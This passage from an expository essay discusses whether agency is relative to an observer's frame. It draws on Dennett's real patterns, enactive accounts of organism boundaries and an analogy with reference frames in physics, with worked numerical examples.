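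In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) raise a different realist objection to the intentional stance, arguing that predicting what a system does isn't the same as finding the mechanism that makes it act. They also worry that the result depends on how much agency the observer assumed at the start. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and being the real origin of one's own acts. To explain the last, they propose that a system's large-scale state can follow its own laws and control the system's parts through feedback, without breaking any physical law.

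Frame theorists could accept much of this. If one researcher uses "agency" for pursuing goals and another for generating them, they can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Specifying which level each means removes the disagreement. Ohmura and colleagues also take the boundary between system and environment as given, because they want to explain how an act starts inside a system, which requires a boundary.

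### Boundaries that organisms make

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a cell doesn't need an observer to give it a boundary. They cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguished the identity people give to an artefact from the identity an organism has for itself. What counts as part of a clock depends on people's interest in telling the time, but a cell repairs its membrane even if nobody looks at it. This view is part of the *enactive* approach to the mind, which explains agency by how living things sustain themselves through their own activity.

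On this account, whether a process belongs to the system depends on which processes support which. A plant depends on sunlight, but the sun doesn't depend on the plant, so sunlight is part of the plant's environment. We can test such claims by separating the parts. If we divided a cell down the middle, each half would lose processes it needed, so an observer can't put the boundary there and expect either half to behave as a self-sustaining individual.

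This is good evidence that some boundaries aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't settle every case. A spider builds its web, and the web catches the food that lets the spider build again. Each supports the other, so the criterion seems to make the web part of the spider. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open the status of tools and whether features of the environment that depend on an agent should count as part of it. The answer may depend on the timescale, since a spider can do without its web for a minute but perhaps not for a month.

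They also concede that their account of action involves some choice. Their diver acts by changing the conditions of an interaction, but the person making the model often decides what counts as changing a condition and what counts as ordinary interaction. They would like a definition that we could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabeled variables to identify the system, its environment and its norms, and to determine whether the system is acting as an agent. They don't claim to have found one. Such a definition would be a serious problem for frame-dependence, though we would still have to choose what to put in the model.

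The agent's own point of view gives another reason to prefer some frames. We see a bacterium swimming through space toward a higher concentration of food. The bacterium can detect only whether the concentration rises or falls over time, so we supply the map of its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues want to describe an agent's world in terms of what is available to the agent. An observer still has to work out what is available to the bacterium, but the answer depends on the bacterium's chemistry.

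### Real patterns

Dennett takes a position between realists about agency and those who think it depends only on the observer. We choose whether to treat something as a rational agent, but our choice doesn't determine how well doing so predicts its behaviour.

Dennett explains what makes a pattern real with an example that has nothing to do with minds. Each of ten rows has ninety dots, alternating between ten black and ten white, so that the picture shows five black bars. Some dots are then changed to the other colour at random. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but giving the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions usually takes fewer. Dennett considers a pattern real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has found that description.

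We can calculate how short the list of exceptions can be, on average, if we encode it as efficiently as possible:

| Share of dots changed | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

The rule for the bars also takes some bits, but few enough that the bars are still a real pattern when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half are wrong, the rule saves no bits, so the bars are no longer a real pattern.

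Two people can use different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with an error rate of 5%. Suppose Jones is right 75% of the time and both bet £1 at even odds. On average, Jones gains 50p per bet and Brown gains 90p. But if Jones can place two bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, Jones earns more. Neither has the wrong pattern, and neither could make money if their pattern weren't in the data. Astrologers also see patterns in the world, but Dennett remarks that people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, never by betting on them.

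The Game of Life provides a case closer to agency. In principle, we could build a computer out of gliders and other patterns and have it play chess. We could predict its next move by applying the Game of Life's rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. Or we could work out which chess move is best and predict that one. The second method can fail, because the program may play badly or a stray pattern may break the machine, but it takes far less work. Nobody has to see the cells as a chess player, but someone who does will predict much better than someone who sees them as a draughts player.

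*Formalising the intentional stance 2* also treats the stance as optional, and questions whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle. An optional description still has to meet some standard, such as Biehl and Virgo's requirement that it be consistent or Dennett's that it help us predict behaviour. Describing a rock as wanting to convince everyone it is a rock fails Dennett's test, because we can predict the rock's behaviour just as well without assuming that desire.

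Dennett also has a partial answer to the complaint that prediction doesn't reveal causes. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the colour of the lettering will matter less than whether people understand the words. We can test this by changing the sign. Dennett concludes that a pattern of belief that lets us predict behaviour in this way has real causal power. But the experiment doesn't show how a brain produces the belief, which is what Ohmura and colleagues want to know.

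Dennett's position leaves observers more freedom than many realists would like. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without making it any less real. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed, because two interpretations of the same person may predict different choices. Each may be right on some occasions and wrong on others, and both may do equally well in the long run. He argues that there may then be no deeper fact that decides between them, so the observer can choose on practical grounds.

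Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a pattern. If the system has the pattern, a short program can carry out the interpretation. For the chess player in the Game of Life, the program would translate arrangements of cells into moves. We could match successive states of a rock to the moves in a famous chess game, but the program would have to contain the game, because the rock doesn't supply it. This test would exclude many trivial interpretations, though the length of a program still depends partly on the programming language.

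### The comparison with physics

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a quantity can be relative without being a matter of opinion. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train that is moving at 30. The passenger's velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. At everyday speeds, we convert between them by adding:

velocity relative to the ground = velocity relative to the train + velocity of the train

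Other quantities are *invariant*, meaning they are the same in both frames. If a second passenger is sitting still, the two passengers' velocities differ by 1 metre per second whether we measure from the train or from the ground. In Einstein's theory, the conversion is more complicated, and the speed of light is invariant.

For agency to be relative in this way, we would need to know which frames are allowed, how to convert results between them, and what stays the same in all of them.

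We already have some of the conversions. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a perfect thermostat's goal beats a coin toss by 0.69 per choice. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a simple rule, which does about equally well. Since the rule also beats a coin toss by 0.69, we can convert one result into the other:

goal's lead over a coin toss = goal's lead over the rule + rule's lead over a coin toss

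0.69 = 0 + 0.69

The same method works for Orseau and colleagues' triangle, which took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon. The agent explanation scores 72.0 and the device explanation 83.5, where lower is better. Choosing at random among four moves would score 66 × ln 4, or 91.5. The agent explanation beats random choice by 19.5 and the device explanation beats it by 8.0, so the gap between them is still 11.5. As with the passengers, the difference between any two explanations doesn't depend on the baseline.

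Some other changes of frame also follow rules. If we swap agent and environment, empowerment and plasticity change places. Jiang showed that moving the boundary doesn't change the average reward of a fixed policy. A system that counts as adaptive under one list of meaningful changes also counts as adaptive under any longer list that includes the first.

*Agency under indefinite causality* (2025) gives an example from a branch of quantum theory in which events need not have a definite order. It starts with a collection of inputs and outputs and treats an agent as a consistent way of grouping them. There are often several such groupings. Once we choose one, another may no longer define an agent from the first one's perspective, so the theory restricts which agents we can describe together. Grouping inputs and outputs doesn't give anything a goal, so the example covers only part of what a frame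 for agency would need.

Nobody has yet provided rules for changing all four choices together, and there is no agreement on which frames to allow. Without some limit, looking for systems that are agents in every frame is pointless, because nothing, not even a person, is an agent in a frame where no goal counts as meaningful. At the other extreme, the wall would be an agent if we counted every goal as meaningful and every change in output as adapting, and left the wrecking-ball operator out of our variables.

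Physicists' simplest laws hold only in *inertial* frames, where an object with no forces on it stays at rest or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. We can check by experiment whether a frame is inertial. For example, passengers on a braking train can tell without looking outside that theirs isn't.

Dennett's bets suggest a similar check for agency. We could allow a frame only if it helps us predict what a system will do, even after we interfere with its surroundings. The frame without the operator would fail if we sent the operator home, because the wall would stay standing no matter how useful its fall would be. A bacterium might count as an agent in every frame that passed. For the thermostat, the result would still depend on whether we compared its goal with a coin toss or with a two-line rule, but we would know how to convert between the two.
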